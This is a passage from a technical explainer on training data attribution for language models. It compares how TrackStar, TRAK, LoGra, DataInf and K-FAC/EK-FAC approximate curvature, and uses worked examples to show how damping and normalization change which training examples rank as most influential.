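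In a network with more parameters than training examples, sharing is usually incomplete, because no example's gradient is an exact combination of the others. Without damping, and ignoring directions that no training gradient reaches, an example's empirical Fisher score is then its gradient's coefficient in the weighted sum of training gradients that best approximates the query gradient. If an example's gradient doubles in length and nothing else changes, its coefficient halves. The inverse scaling of the isolated case therefore holds for every example, although differences in direction can outweigh it.

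### TrackStar

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, developed TrackStar to search the entire pretraining corpus of a language model with eight billion parameters. TrackStar turns the gradient of each training passage and each query into a short vector:

v(z) = R^(−1/2) P [∇L(z) / √V]

The score is the cosine of the angle between the vectors of the passage and the query.

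V contains the average squared gradient of each parameter, which the optimizer has already estimated during training. Dividing by √V keeps a few parameters with unusually large gradients from dominating the dot product. Because both vectors in the dot product are divided by it, this amounts to a correction by the diagonal of the empirical Fisher. Sindlinger and colleagues leave V out of their version.

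P is a random projection, which compresses the gradient to 65,536 numbers while roughly preserving dot products. A full projection matrix would be enormous, so TrackStar groups the gradients into 16 blocks of layers and multiplies each block by one small random matrix on the left and another on the right. The result is a 64 by 64 matrix per block.

TrackStar estimates its curvature matrix, R, from the compressed gradients. As Sindlinger and colleagues note, these gradients use the observed labels, so R is a compressed empirical Fisher. For text, R also differs from the true Fisher in that TrackStar sums the gradients of all the tokens in a passage before taking the outer product. This leaves products between the errors on different tokens, which would average to zero if the model drew each token's label independently.

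Chang and colleagues found that the training gradients alone gave poor search results. Their queries were facts in a fixed template, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country", and many of the top passages merely resembled the template. They therefore used a mixture,

R = α R_query + (1 − α) R_train

where R_query is the same kind of average over the query gradients. Directions common to all the queries, including the template, then have high curvature and count for less. They chose α so that this affected roughly the top 1,000 of the 65,536 directions, which meant 0.90 for a set of Wikipedia sentences and 0.99 for the pretraining corpus. R_query alone would exaggerate directions that are rare among the queries, and with few queries it might have no inverse.

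Multiplying by R^(−1/2) is called whitening because, if R were computed from those vectors alone, the results would have the same mean square in every direction. Whitening both vectors before taking their dot product has the same effect as putting R⁻¹ between them. TrackStar then scales every vector to length 1, so that long passages with large gradients don't rank at the top for every query. In the TrackStar experiments, this normalization improved the results more than any form of curvature correction did.

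Normalization does not undo the reversal in the example of A and B. If R comes only from the two training gradients, their whitened vectors already have length 1, and the cosines are 1.00 for A and 0.01 for B. If the true Fisher replaces R, both cosines are 0.71, because normalization removes the size of the gradient, which was B's only advantage. The mixture helps more than normalization. If the queries vary independently in the two directions, with an average square of 1 in each, and α = 0.9, the cosines are 0.73 for A and 0.69 for B. The query gradients act like damping in the directions in which the queries vary, which nearly removes the effect of A's and B's own squared gradients.

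The amount of data also matters. In the pretraining corpus of 365 million passages, each block has about 89,000 passages for each of its 4,096 dimensions, so a single passage has little effect on its own divisor. The same compression would leave fewer than 1.5 examples per dimension in the set of 5,900 examples of bad career advice. I would therefore worry more about the empirical Fisher in fine-tuning than in pretraining.

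### Other methods based on gradient products

TRAK, the attribution method of Park and colleagues, also inverts a matrix of outer products of compressed gradients, but these are gradients of the model's output instead of its loss. For two classes, the output is the log-odds, and for more classes it is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct class. The size of the error, 1 − p, enters the score once, as a separate factor, and is not squared in the matrix. In the example, TRAK's matrix is 1 in both directions and the scores are 0.01 and 0.99, so B still scores higher. With two classes, weighting each outer product by p(1 − p) would give the Gauss-Newton matrix exactly. Park and colleagues dropped these weights after finding that they made little difference. TRAK also averages over several models trained on random subsets of the data and sets small scores to zero.

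Compression can hide influential examples whichever gradients go into the matrix. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that projecting d parameters down to k dimensions shrinks an example's influence on itself by a factor of order k/d, while the paper's upper bound on the scores of unrelated examples shrinks only with the square root of k/d. If k is a hundredth of d, an example's influence on itself might fall to a hundredth of its original value, while the bound on noise from unrelated examples falls to a tenth.

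LoGra (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024, *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*) is closer to TrackStar. It uses loss gradients at the observed labels, and its derivation explicitly replaces the Fisher with the empirical Fisher. LoGra compresses each layer's inputs and backpropagated gradients before multiplying them, so it never forms the full gradient. It uses ordinary damping and has no query mixture, so apart from compression it would give A and B the near tie in the table. For large language models, Choe and colleagues also normalized the scores, for the same reason as in TrackStar.

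Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DataInf*, designed their method for fine-tuning with small add-on layers. They justify using gradient products with an identity that equates the average Hessian with the average outer product. However, the identity holds for labels drawn from the model, while their formula uses the labels in the data, so it supports the true Fisher and not the matrix they invert. DataInf then replaces the inverse of the average with the average of the inverses:

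((1/N) Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹ ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ (gᵢgᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹

Each term on the right has a simple closed form, so DataInf needs no matrix inversion. The swap also changes the ranking. Only one of the N terms contains the square of a given example's gradient, and in an isolated direction all the others equal 1/λ. With a damping of 0.01, A scores about 1 and B about 50. This is close to the true Fisher's result, although DataInf starts from the empirical Fisher. With many examples, the scores in such directions approach gradient similarity.

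This may help explain a result that puzzled Kwon and colleagues. They flipped a fifth of the labels in four text classification datasets and tested whether influence scores could find them. DataInf did about as well as exact inversion of the same damped matrix, and sometimes better. They suggested that damping might have hurt the exact version, or that influence isn't designed to detect wrong labels. Exact inversion may also have divided the flipped examples' gradients by their own squares, though nobody has tested this.

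### Why methods use the observed labels

The main attraction of the empirical Fisher is that it takes little extra computation. To score the training data, a method must already compute the gradient of every example at its observed label. If it compresses and stores these gradients, it can build the empirical Fisher from them with no further passes through the network. TrackStar's curvature consists of 16 matrices with 4,096 rows each, small enough to invert directly. The stored gradients can be reused for every later query, so a new set of queries requires a new mixture but no new training gradients.

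TrackStar's index of the pretraining corpus takes up 87 terabytes, and Chang and colleagues stopped at 65,536 dimensions for lack of memory, although the results for their largest model were still improving. Choe and colleagues compared LoGra with EK-FAC on a model with eight billion parameters and a billion tokens of text. LoGra stored 3.5 terabytes and EK-FAC only 89 gigabytes, but LoGra scored about 79,000 pairs of queries and training examples per second, compared with 12 for EK-FAC. EK-FAC was slower because it had to recompute the training gradients for each batch of queries. Choe and colleagues estimated that it would take 11,300 hours on one A100 GPU to process 256 queries.

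Most of this advantage comes from compression and storage, not from the choice of labels. Kunstner and colleagues point out that drawing one random label per input from the model gives an unbiased, if noisy, estimate of the true Fisher with the same amount of computation as the empirical one. The label has to be random because always taking the most likely label biases the estimate and, for squared loss, makes every gradient zero. A method like TrackStar could draw labels for a sample of the training data, compress the resulting gradients, add their outer products to R and then discard the gradients. This would need extra passes through the network for that sample, but no more storage.

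## How K-FAC and EK-FAC approximate the curvature

TrackStar and LoGra compress the gradients to make the curvature matrix manageable, whereas Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) keeps the gradients at full size and simplifies the matrix. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) introduced K-FAC to speed up training. For each layer, K-FAC stores two small matrices that together approximate the true Fisher, which for a language model equals the Gauss-Newton matrix G. Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC (EK-FAC) replaces K-FAC's eigenvalues with measured ones. Grosse and colleagues were the first to use EK-FAC for influence functions.

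### The curvature of one linear layer

A linear layer multiplies a vector of input activations, a, by a matrix of weights. The output gradient, δ, contains the derivative of the loss with respect to each of the layer's outputs. The weight from input i to output j affects the loss only through output j, so its gradient is aᵢδⱼ. The gradient of the whole layer is therefore the outer product δaᵀ. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, the 20,480 numbers in a and δ determine the gradients of 67 million weights.

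G has an entry for every pair of weights in the model. K-FAC sets the entry to zero whenever the two weights belong to different layers. This leaves one square block per layer along the diagonal, so it is called a block-diagonal approximation. Each block can then be inverted separately, but even the block for the layer described above has 4.5 quadrillion entries.

K-FAC therefore also simplifies the blocks. For the weight from input i to output j and the weight from input k to output l, the entry in G is an average of products, which K-FAC replaces with a product of averages:

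average of (aᵢaₖ)(δⱼδₗ) ≈ (average of aᵢaₖ) × (average of δⱼδₗ)

This is exact if the activations are independent of the output gradients. In matrix form,

G_layer ≈ A ⊗ S, where A = average of aaᵀ and S = average of δδᵀ

The Kronecker product A ⊗ S contains every product of an entry of A and an entry of S. A is m × m and S is n × n, so together they have 285 million entries for the example layer.

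A single example's contribution to the block is a Kronecker product, which is why the tutorial *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) calls the structure "natural". The error comes from averaging over examples. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (Mlodozeniec, Eschenhagen and colleagues, 2025) notes that the approximation is also exact for a deep network without nonlinear activations, trained with squared loss. In such a network, a layer's output has the same effect on the final output for every input, so the activations carry no information about S. They usually do in a nonlinear network, and Hong and colleagues give the example of input patterns that cause both high activations and large errors, a connection that K-FAC cannot represent.

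The Kronecker form makes inversion easy because (A ⊗ S)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹. To apply the inverse to a gradient arranged as an n × m matrix V, we compute S⁻¹VA⁻¹. This requires inverting an n × n matrix and an m × m matrix instead of one nm × nm matrix.

Damping complicates this, because A ⊗ S plus a multiple of the identity is no longer a Kronecker product, as *A Kronecker-factored approximate Fisher matrix for convolution layers* (2016) points out. We can still apply the damped inverse to a gradient by using eigenvectors. Each eigenvector of A ⊗ S combines one eigenvector of A with one of S, and its eigenvalue is the product of their eigenvalues. We rotate the gradient into the basis of these eigenvectors, divide each component by the corresponding eigenvalue plus the damping constant, and rotate back.

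### An example where K-FAC gets the curvature wrong

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and its data consist of two equally likely cases. In the first, the activations are (2, 0) and the output gradient is (1, 0). In the second, the activations are (0, 1) and the output gradient is (0, 2). Drawing labels from the model would also randomly flip the sign of the output gradient, but this doesn't affect the curvature.

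The first case has a gradient of 2 on the weight from input 1 to output 1, and the second has a gradient of 2 on the weight from input 2 to output 2. All other gradients are zero. Averaging the squared gradients over the two cases gives a true curvature of 2 for each of these weights and 0 for the others. The entries of G that pair different weights are also zero.

K-FAC averages the activations and output gradients separately, which gives the matrices A and S, respectively. A has 2 and 0.5 on its diagonal, and S has 0.5 and 2. The table shows their products and the inverse curvature at a damping of 0.1.

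| Weight (input, output) | True curvature | K-FAC | EK-FAC | Damped inverse, K-FAC | Damped inverse, EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| (1, 2) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.24 | 10 |
| (2, 1) | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 2.86 | 10 |
| (2, 2) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.91 | 0.48 |

K-FAC assigns the highest curvature to weight (1, 2), even though that weight's gradient is always zero. Input 1 and the gradient at output 2 are both large on average, but in every case at least one of them is zero.

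This error matters when a rare example does combine the two. Suppose a third case, with activations (1, 0) and output gradient (0, 1), occurs once in a thousand examples. Its only nonzero gradient is 1, on weight (1, 2), where the true curvature is now 0.001. The correct damped inverse is 9.9, but K-FAC's is still 0.24. K-FAC therefore underestimates this example's influence by a factor of about 40, so an investigator looking for a few strange training examples could miss it.

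Filling in unseen combinations can also help, because curvature estimates often come from limited data. With 32 examples of one token each, an average of full gradient products has at most 32 nonzero eigenvalues, while A ⊗ S can have 32 × 32 = 1,024. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran into this limit in *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* with models that process images and text. Their empirical Fisher, built from 32 examples, covered so few directions that correcting a gradient with it barely changed the gradient's direction, so they switched to EK-FAC.

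### How EK-FAC corrects the eigenvalues

George, Laurent and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis*, proposed keeping K-FAC's eigenvectors and measuring the curvature along each of them directly. If u is an eigenvector of A and v is an eigenvector of S, the two methods assign these eigenvalues to the combined direction:

K-FAC: (average of (uᵀa)²) × (average of (vᵀδ)²)

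EK-FAC: average of (uᵀa)²(vᵀδ)²

In the two-case example, the eigenvectors point along the individual inputs and outputs, so EK-FAC measures the squared gradient of each weight and recovers the true block exactly. When both methods use the same data, EK-FAC's eigenvalues always have the same sum as the true block's. Here that sum is 4, while K-FAC's eigenvalues add up to 6.25.

TrackStar's division by √V also uses measured squared gradients, but for individual parameters. EK-FAC first rotates the gradient into directions in which its components should be less correlated. George and colleagues found that correlations among 250 parameters from a small network trained on handwritten digits were much weaker after the rotation.

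George and colleagues also proved that EK-FAC is never further from the true block than K-FAC, as measured by the sum of squared errors over all entries. They say in a footnote that the proof doesn't extend to the inverse, and inversion magnifies small errors in the flattest directions. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee better influence scores from EK-FAC.

### The procedure and its costs

The steps below compute EK-FAC influence scores. The costs are for one layer and leave out constant factors, except where a step gives them.

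1. Run the model on a sample of the training text and draw a label for each token from the model's predictions. The input remains the real text. Backpropagate from these labels and add each token's aaᵀ and δδᵀ to running averages. This needs memory for m² + n² numbers and takes m² + n² multiplications per token, in addition to the usual forward and backward passes.
2. Find the eigenvectors of A and S, and store them as the columns of Q_A and Q_S. The work grows with m³ + n³.
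3. Go through a sample of the data again, drawing labels as before. Rotate each example's gradient V into the eigenvector directions by computing Q_SᵀVQ_A, square every entry, and average over examples. The resulting eigenvalues require memory for another mn numbers. Each rotation takes mn(m + n) multiplications.
4. For each query, rotate the gradient in the same way, divide each entry by its eigenvalue plus the damping constant, and rotate back. This takes 2mn(m + n) multiplications and gives the inverse-Hessian-vector product.
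5. For each training example, compute the gradient and take its dot product with the result of step 4. Add up the dot products from all layers. Each one takes mn multiplications, in addition to the work of computing the gradient.

K-FAC skips step 3 and uses the products of the eigenvalues of A and S in step 4. Steps 1 to 3 are needed only once per model. Step 5 is the bottleneck for a large corpus, because computing a gradient for every training sequence takes about as much computation as pretraining.

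Grosse and colleagues calculate that EK-FAC stores m/n + n/m + 1 numbers for each weight in an m × n layer. This comes to 3 for a square layer and 5.25 for a layer with one side four times as long as the other, which is common in transformers. For their largest models, they saved memory by dividing each layer's matrices into smaller blocks, which discards further correlations.

*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports timings for EK-FAC on a small language model. Preparation took 1.17 hours, after which scoring 500 training examples for one query took 3.6 seconds. Conjugate gradient, an iterative solver, needed no preparation but took 914 seconds per query. At these speeds, EK-FAC takes less total time from the fifth query on.

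### What EK-FAC cannot repair

EK-FAC corrects the eigenvalues but keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors, which may be wrong. Suppose there are two equally likely cases, and the activations and output gradient are both (2, 1) in the first and both (2, −1) in the second. A and S are then both diagonal, with entries 4 and 1, so K-FAC's eigenvectors again point along individual weights. But the gradients of the weights at positions (1, 2) and (2, 1) are both 2 in the first case and both −2 in the second, so the true eigenvectors combine these two weights.

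Because these two gradients always move together, the true curvature is 8 in the direction that raises both weights equally and 0 in the direction that raises one and lowers the other. EK-FAC estimates the curvature for each weight separately and gets 4 for both, as K-FAC does. With a damping of 0.1, the correct inverse is 0.12 in the first direction and 10 in the second, but EK-FAC uses 0.24 in both. More data would not fix this error, because EK-FAC ignores the correlation between the two weights' gradients.

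EK-FAC also cannot restore the coupling between layers. In the earlier network with output w₁·w₂, every entry of G is 1 at w = (1, 1). The weights belong to different layers, so the block-diagonal approximation keeps only the diagonal entries and turns G into the identity matrix. Each block is a single number that is already exact, so EK-FAC changes nothing. The influence score becomes equivalent to gradient similarity, and the matrix no longer captures that raising one weight while lowering the other leaves the output unchanged.

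How much this matters depends on how similarly different layers affect the model's outputs. Hong and colleagues cite a theoretical result for networks with one hidden layer at random initialization, where the coupling between layers becomes small relative to the blocks within layers as the number of output classes grows. Language models choose among tens of thousands of tokens, so this is encouraging, but they are much deeper and their weights are trained. They also cite an argument that, under cross-entropy loss, the coupling shrinks as predictions become confident. In G, however, confident predictions also shrink the blocks within layers, so the coupling need not become less important.

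One benefit of dropping the coupling between layers is that the influence score becomes a sum of separate contributions from each layer. Grosse and colleagues used this to study which layers carry which kinds of influence. These contributions partly reflect the approximation, since the full inverse of G would also contain terms that each involve two layers.

### Adapting EK-FAC to transformers

A transformer applies the same weights to every token in a sequence, so a layer's gradient is a sum of outer products, one per token. The curvature depends on the square of this sum, which includes products between different tokens' terms. Grosse and colleagues describe two extremes for a sequence of T tokens. The curvature is T times that of one token if the tokens' contributions are independent, and T² times that of one token if they are identical. Directions related to grammar might be close to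 the first extreme, and those related to topic closer to the second. Drawing each label independently doesn't remove the products between different tokens' terms, because attention lets the error on one token affect the gradients at several earlier positions.

Grosse and colleagues estimate A and S as if the tokens were independent. In step 3, however, they sum the gradient over all the tokens in a sequence before squaring it, so the eigenvalues include the correlations between tokens, at least along the chosen eigenvectors. This is another advantage of EK-FAC over K-FAC, which has no such step.

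*Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2023) describes two ways to build A and S when weights are shared. K-FAC-expand treats each token as a separate example, as Grosse and colleagues do. K-FAC-reduce first sums the activations and the output gradients over the sequence, so it also multiplies one token's activations by another token's output gradient. K-FAC-expand suits models with a separate loss for each token, while K-FAC-reduce suits models that combine all positions into one prediction, such as image classifiers. The choice can affect attribution. In the diffusion models that Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested, K-FAC-expand predicted the results of retraining noticeably better than K-FAC-reduce.

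#### Attention parameters

Grosse and colleagues computed influence only through the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately and contain most of a transformer's parameters. They treated the attention layers, which move information between tokens, as fixed, and acknowledged that this probably misses some influence. Leaving these layers out is a bigger problem than a poor curvature estimate, because an example's score then excludes whatever it taught them.

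Bao and colleagues included the attention matrices. In their small model, the rank correlation between EK-FAC scores and conjugate gradient scores was 0.612 with attention and 0.523 without it. They conclude that attention contributed 14.5 percent of the total influence, but that figure equals the relative drop in correlation, which doesn't measure a share of influence.

Within an attention layer, the query matrix (unrelated to the "query" behavior under investigation) and the key matrix together determine how much one token attends to another. Treating them as separate blocks ignores this interaction. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) instead stacks them into one larger matrix. Both receive the same input, so they can share A, while the larger S also records how their output gradients vary together. The paper keeps separate blocks for the value and output matrices,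 partly because the value matrix receives individual tokens and the output matrix receives mixtures of tokens.

The joint block recovers only the part of the coupling that is in G. Queries and keys multiply each other, like the two weights in w₁·w₂, so the full Hessian also has a term that depends on the output errors. G leaves out this term, so every version of K-FAC built on G does too.

#### Adapters

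Fine-tuning often trains only a small set of weights added to the model, called an adapter. In the most common kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a layer's original weights stay fixed and training adjusts two thin matrices whose product is added to them. If only the adapter changed, as in the career-advice experiment, restricting attribution to it loses nothing, whereas ignoring attention layers that were trained leaves out some of the weights that changed.

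EK-FAC can treat each of an adapter's two thin matrices as a linear layer, but this reduces memory use much less than it reduces the number of weights. Take a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs and an adapter of rank 16, meaning that 16 numbers pass between the two thin matrices. The adapter has 128 times fewer weights than the layer, but EK-FAC stores about 34 million numbers for it, compared with 50 million for the full layer. This is because one thin matrix has 4,096 inputs and the other has 4,096 outputs, so each needs a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of eigenvectors.

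Treating the blocks separately also misses a flat direction in every LoRA adapter. Scaling one thin matrix up and the other down by the same factor leaves their product unchanged, so G has zero curvature in that direction. The same problem arose with w₁·w₂, and correcting the eigenvalues within each block cannot fix it.

#### Damping for each layer

Curvature can differ greatly between layers, so a damping constant that barely affects one layer may overwhelm the curvature of another. Grosse and colleagues therefore set each layer's damping to a tenth of the average eigenvalue of its curvature matrix. In the PBRF, this penalizes changes to the weights more strongly in layers with high average curvature.

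A few large eigenvalues can dominate that average. If a layer has ten eigenvalues of 100 and 990 of 0.01, the average is about 1 and the damping is about 0.1, ten times as large as most of the eigenvalues. The method then treats those 990 directions almost identically, and the scores hardly reflect their curvature, even if EK-FAC measured it accurately.

### Direct checks of EK-FAC

The best direct check compares EK-FAC with the exact matrix, which is possible only for small models. In such tests, Yao and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.997 to 0.9996 between vectors corrected with EK-FAC and those corrected with the exact matrix, when they built EK-FAC from whole examples. A cosine of 0.997 still allows an error of almost 8 percent of the vector's length, which is enough to reorder examples with similar scores.

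A high cosine is also weak evidence if the correction hardly changes the gradient. Yao and colleagues found a cosine of 0.987 between a gradient before and after correction with the empirical Fisher from 32 examples, which they took as a sign that the correction was doing almost nothing. EK-FAC's cosine would have to be well above the uncorrected gradient's in the same test to show that EK-FAC captures useful curvature.

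The full-size experiments involved about 600 million parameters, too many to form the exact matrix. An iterative solver did not give a reliable reference either, because its error did not decrease consistently even with heavy damping. The near-perfect agreement therefore applies only to the small tests.

Bao and colleagues tested how well EK-FAC ranks training examples, using conjugate gradient as the reference. EK-FAC's correlation with conjugate gradient was 0.612, compared with 0.518 for LiSSA, the iterative method from the PBRF experiments, and 0.219 for gradient similarity. But the analyzed layers had only about 1.6 million parameters, and the test used ten queries with 500 training examples each. Conjugate gradient is also approximate, so some of the disagreement may come from its errors rather than EK-FAC's.

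Grosse and colleagues used the PBRF as their reference instead, for several small networks and a language model with 810 million parameters. EK-FAC matched the PBRF about as well as LiSSA did, and both did better than gradient similarity. For the language model, they had to approximate the PBRF by running many optimization steps, and they averaged the results over only five queries.

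## When a change of curvature reorders the training examples

EK-FAC scores can be wrong and still rank the training examples correctly. An investigator who asks which career advice made the model harmful relies mostly on that ranking, so a curvature error matters most when it changes the order of two examples. Whether it does depends on the query and the two examples as well as on the curvature matrix.

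### The score as a sum over directions

Take the eigenvectors of the curvature matrix as directions. Write qₖ and gₖ(z) for the components of the query gradient and of example z's gradient along direction k, σₖ for the eigenvalue, and λ for the damping constant. The influence score is then

score(z) = Σₖ qₖ gₖ(z) / (σₖ + λ)

Each direction adds to the influence score the product of the two gradients' components along it, divided by its damped curvature. Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, write TRAK scores in this form to explain why the scores are so sensitive. For an image classifier, the largest eigenvalue of the damped curvature matrix was 271,000 times the smallest, so the same product of components counted 271,000 times as much along the flattest direction as along the steepest.

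In practice the two components are seldom equal, because gradients tend to be smaller in flat directions. If the training labels follow the model's predictions, the mean square of the training gradients along direction k is σₖ, so a typical component has size √σₖ. Choe and colleagues measure both gradients in these units. Writing cₖ for the rescaled components, the score becomes

score(z) = Σₖ [σₖ / (σₖ + λ)] cₖ(q) cₖ(z)

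Every direction now has the same weight if there is no damping, but with damping, a direction whose eigenvalue equals λ has about half the weight of one whose eigenvalue is much larger.

Suppose there are only two directions, with eigenvalues of 100 and 1. The query gradient is (1, 1), and two training examples have the gradients A = (10, 0) and B = (0, 1). In the career-advice model, the steep direction might control the tone of an answer, which nearly every example affects, and the flat direction might control the willingness to recommend lying, which few examples affect. The plain dot product with the query gradient is 10 for A and 1 for B. Dividing each component by its eigenvalue changes the scores to 0.1 and 1, so B now ranks first.

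Both examples have gradients of typical size for their directions. B scores higher because the query's component in the steep direction is only 1, a tenth of the typical size. If the query gradient were (10, 1), both examples would score 1.

### When the order cannot change

The score is also the dot product of the training gradient with w = (C + λI)⁻¹q, the inverse-Hessian-vector product for the query, where C is the curvature matrix. Suppose two curvature matrices give the vectors w₁ and w₂. If w₂ is a positive multiple of w₁, switching matrices multiplies every score by the same factor, so the order stays the same for any training set. Otherwise, some pairs of possible gradients would swap places, though a particular training set may not contain such a pair.

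The simplest way to get a positive multiple is for the two matrices and their damping to differ by the same scale factor. If an approximation halves both eigenvalues in the example but the damping stays at 6, A leads B by 0.18 to 0.15. With the correct eigenvalues and the same damping, B leads A by 0.14 to 0.09.

Researchers can reorder the training examples by accident when they copy a damping value from one program to another. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out in their work on diffusion models that the public TRAK code adds damping to the curvature of the summed loss, whereas they add it to the curvature of the average loss. With 5,900 training examples, a damping of 5,900 in the TRAK code is equivalent to a damping of 1 in theirs.

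Heavy damping also makes two curvature matrices rank the training examples similarly, because both rankings approach the ranking by gradient dot product. Only examples with nearly equal dot products can still swap places.

Finally, the order does not change if the query lies in a single eigenspace shared by both matrices. An eigenspace is a set of directions with the same eigenvalue, so the inverse matrix only rescales such a query. With a query of (0, 1), A scores zero and B has a positive score, whatever the two eigenvalues are. A language model's answer depends on many things at once, so its gradient is unlikely to lie in a single eigenspace.

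### When two examples swap places

Suppose B leads A by some gap under the correct matrix, and an approximation adds an error to each score. A overtakes B if the error in A's score minus the error in B's score exceeds the gap. For instance, an approximation might put the first eigenvalue at 5 instead of 100. A's score rises from 0.1 to 2 while B's stays at 1, so A now leads. The errors differ by 1.9, which is more than the original gap of 0.9.

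An error that shifts two scores by the same amount doesn't change their order. If no score is off by more than η, only pairs whose scores are within 2η of each other can swap. Li and colleagues apply a similar rule to changes in the training data. They compute an interval for each score and certify a pair's order if the two intervals don't overlap. This certified 68.7 percent of pairs when they measured changes in the data with a distance that takes the curvature into account, and none with ordinary distance. They tested only the classifier's last layer and did not replace one curvature matrix with another, so the 68.7 percent is not an estimate of how many pairs would keep their order after such a replacement.

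For two curvature matrices C₁ and C₂, the change in an example's score is

qᵀ (C₂ + λI)⁻¹ (C₁ − C₂) (C₁ + λI)⁻¹ g(z)

This holds even if the eigenvectors differ. The error C₁ − C₂ matters only where it connects the corrected query gradient with the corrected training gradient, so an approximation can be poor overall and still give the right order for a given query. If the eigenvectors are the same, the contribution of direction k changes by

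qₖ gₖ(z) (σₖ − σ′ₖ) / [(σₖ + λ)(σ′ₖ + λ)]

where σ′ₖ is the approximate eigenvalue. Without damping, an error of 0.5 hardly matters for an eigenvalue of 100 but can double the contribution of a direction whose eigenvalue is 1.

The corrected query gradients w₁ and w₂ can have a high cosine similarity even when they order the training examples very differently. In the example, the corrected gradient is (0.01, 1) with the correct matrix and (0.2, 1) with the approximation, and the cosine between the two is 0.98. They differ only in the steep direction, where training gradients are large. If the training gradients are normally distributed, with mean squares of 100 and 1 along the two directions, the two sets of scores have a correlation of only 0.53, and about a third of all pairs of training examples change order. The high cosines that Yao and colleagues measured for EK-FAC therefore need to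 be checked by comparing the scores of actual training examples.

### How damping changes the order

With the correct eigenvalues, A ranks above B when 10/(100 + λ) is greater than 1/(1 + λ), which means when the damping λ exceeds 10. Damping of 10 raises the steep direction's divisor only from 100 to 110, but it raises the flat direction's from 1 to 11. In a real network, with many directions, the order of two examples can reverse several times as the damping increases, so they may have the same order at low and high damping but the opposite order in between.

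A reversal caused by damping isn't necessarily an error. Bae and colleagues showed that damping acts as a penalty on moving away from the trained weights. With a weak penalty, the model could move a long way along the flat direction in response to B. A strong penalty prevents that move, so A's larger gradient matters more. A claim that B is more influential than A therefore has to specify the size of the adjustment to the weights.

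The choice of damping also has a large effect on accuracy. In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), raising it from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS in one setting. As damping increased, the LDS often rose to a single peak and then fell, but the best settings varied with the dataset and the model. With gradients compressed to 8,192 dimensions, TRAK did poorly at low damping, but after tuning it did better than with fewer dimensions. Comparing two curvature matrices at the same damping value may therefore favor whichever matrix suits that value.

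Some methods drop flat directions. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) keeps only the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues and argues that errors along the others should matter less. In the example, keeping only the first direction gives A a score of 0.1 and B a score of 0, which reverses their order. Dropping directions is safe only if the query and the training examples have little in common along them.

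Stopping an iterative solver early has a similar effect. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that stopping after J steps of size α is roughly equivalent to adding damping of 1/(αJ), and its retraining tests suggest that the flat directions this suppresses are important for accuracy. In the example, a solver with the exact curvature matrix, a step size of 0.009 and no explicit damping has A ahead by 0.10 to 0.09 after ten steps. B takes the lead at the twelfth step and ends up ten times as high as A, so stopping at ten steps would put the wrong example first.

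### What unit normalization removes and keeps

TrackStar and several other methods whiten both gradients, which here means multiplying them by (C + λI)^(−1/2), and rank examples by the cosine between them. Without damping, the whitened query in the example is (0.1, 1), and A and B become (1, 0) and (0, 1). The table compares the scores with these cosines.

| Eigenvalues | Damping | Score of A | Score of B | Cosine for A | Cosine for B |
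|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No curvature correction | n/a | 10 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 100 and 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.995 |
| 100 and 1 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| 5 and 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.91 |

Normalization removes the effect of each whitened gradient's length and, if the damping scales with the curvature matrix, the effect of that matrix's overall scale. The scores still depend on each whitened gradient's direction and on the relative curvature of different directions.

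For an example that lies in a single direction, the eigenvalue then enters only through its square root. This makes the order of A and B more robust. B leads at every damping value, and the mistaken eigenvalue of 5 no longer puts A ahead. The estimate would have to be below 1 for A to lead.

But normalization can also reorder examples by itself. Suppose a third example has the gradient (10, 1), the sum of A's and B's gradients. Its influence score is 1.1, slightly above B's, but its cosine is only 0.77, well below B's 0.995. The cosine is lower because most of the example's effect on the query comes from the flat direction, while half of its squared whitened length is in the steep one. Deleting the third example should change the query more than deleting B, but B is more specific to the query.

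In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) derive two normalizations by asking which training example changes the query most for a limited change to the model. If the limit is on how far the parameters move, the score is divided by the length of C⁻¹g, and A and B tie at 1. If the limit is on the expected squared change in the model's losses, the score is divided by the length of the whitened gradient, so B scores 1 and A scores 0.1. The second normalization ranks examples in the same order as the whitened cosine.

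Their experiments show how strongly normalization can change which training examples rank highest. For an image classifier, they took the five most influential training images for each of 10,000 test images. Without normalization, the same unusual or mislabeled images appeared on many of these lists, which together contained only 4,869 different images. The model gave the labels of those images an average probability of 0.511. With normalization, the lists contained 26,430 different images, and the average probability was 0.928.

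Whether normalization is an improvement depends on the purpose. Barshan and colleagues wanted typical examples that would explain a prediction to a user, but they acknowledge that someone debugging a model may prefer the outliers. Normalization divides out self-influence, which can help find mislabeled examples. An example's self-influence is its influence score when it is also the query, and it equals the squared length of its whitened gradient. When Li and colleagues corrupted a tenth of the training labels, the 20 percent of examples with the highest self-influence included 94.1 percent of the corrupted ones.

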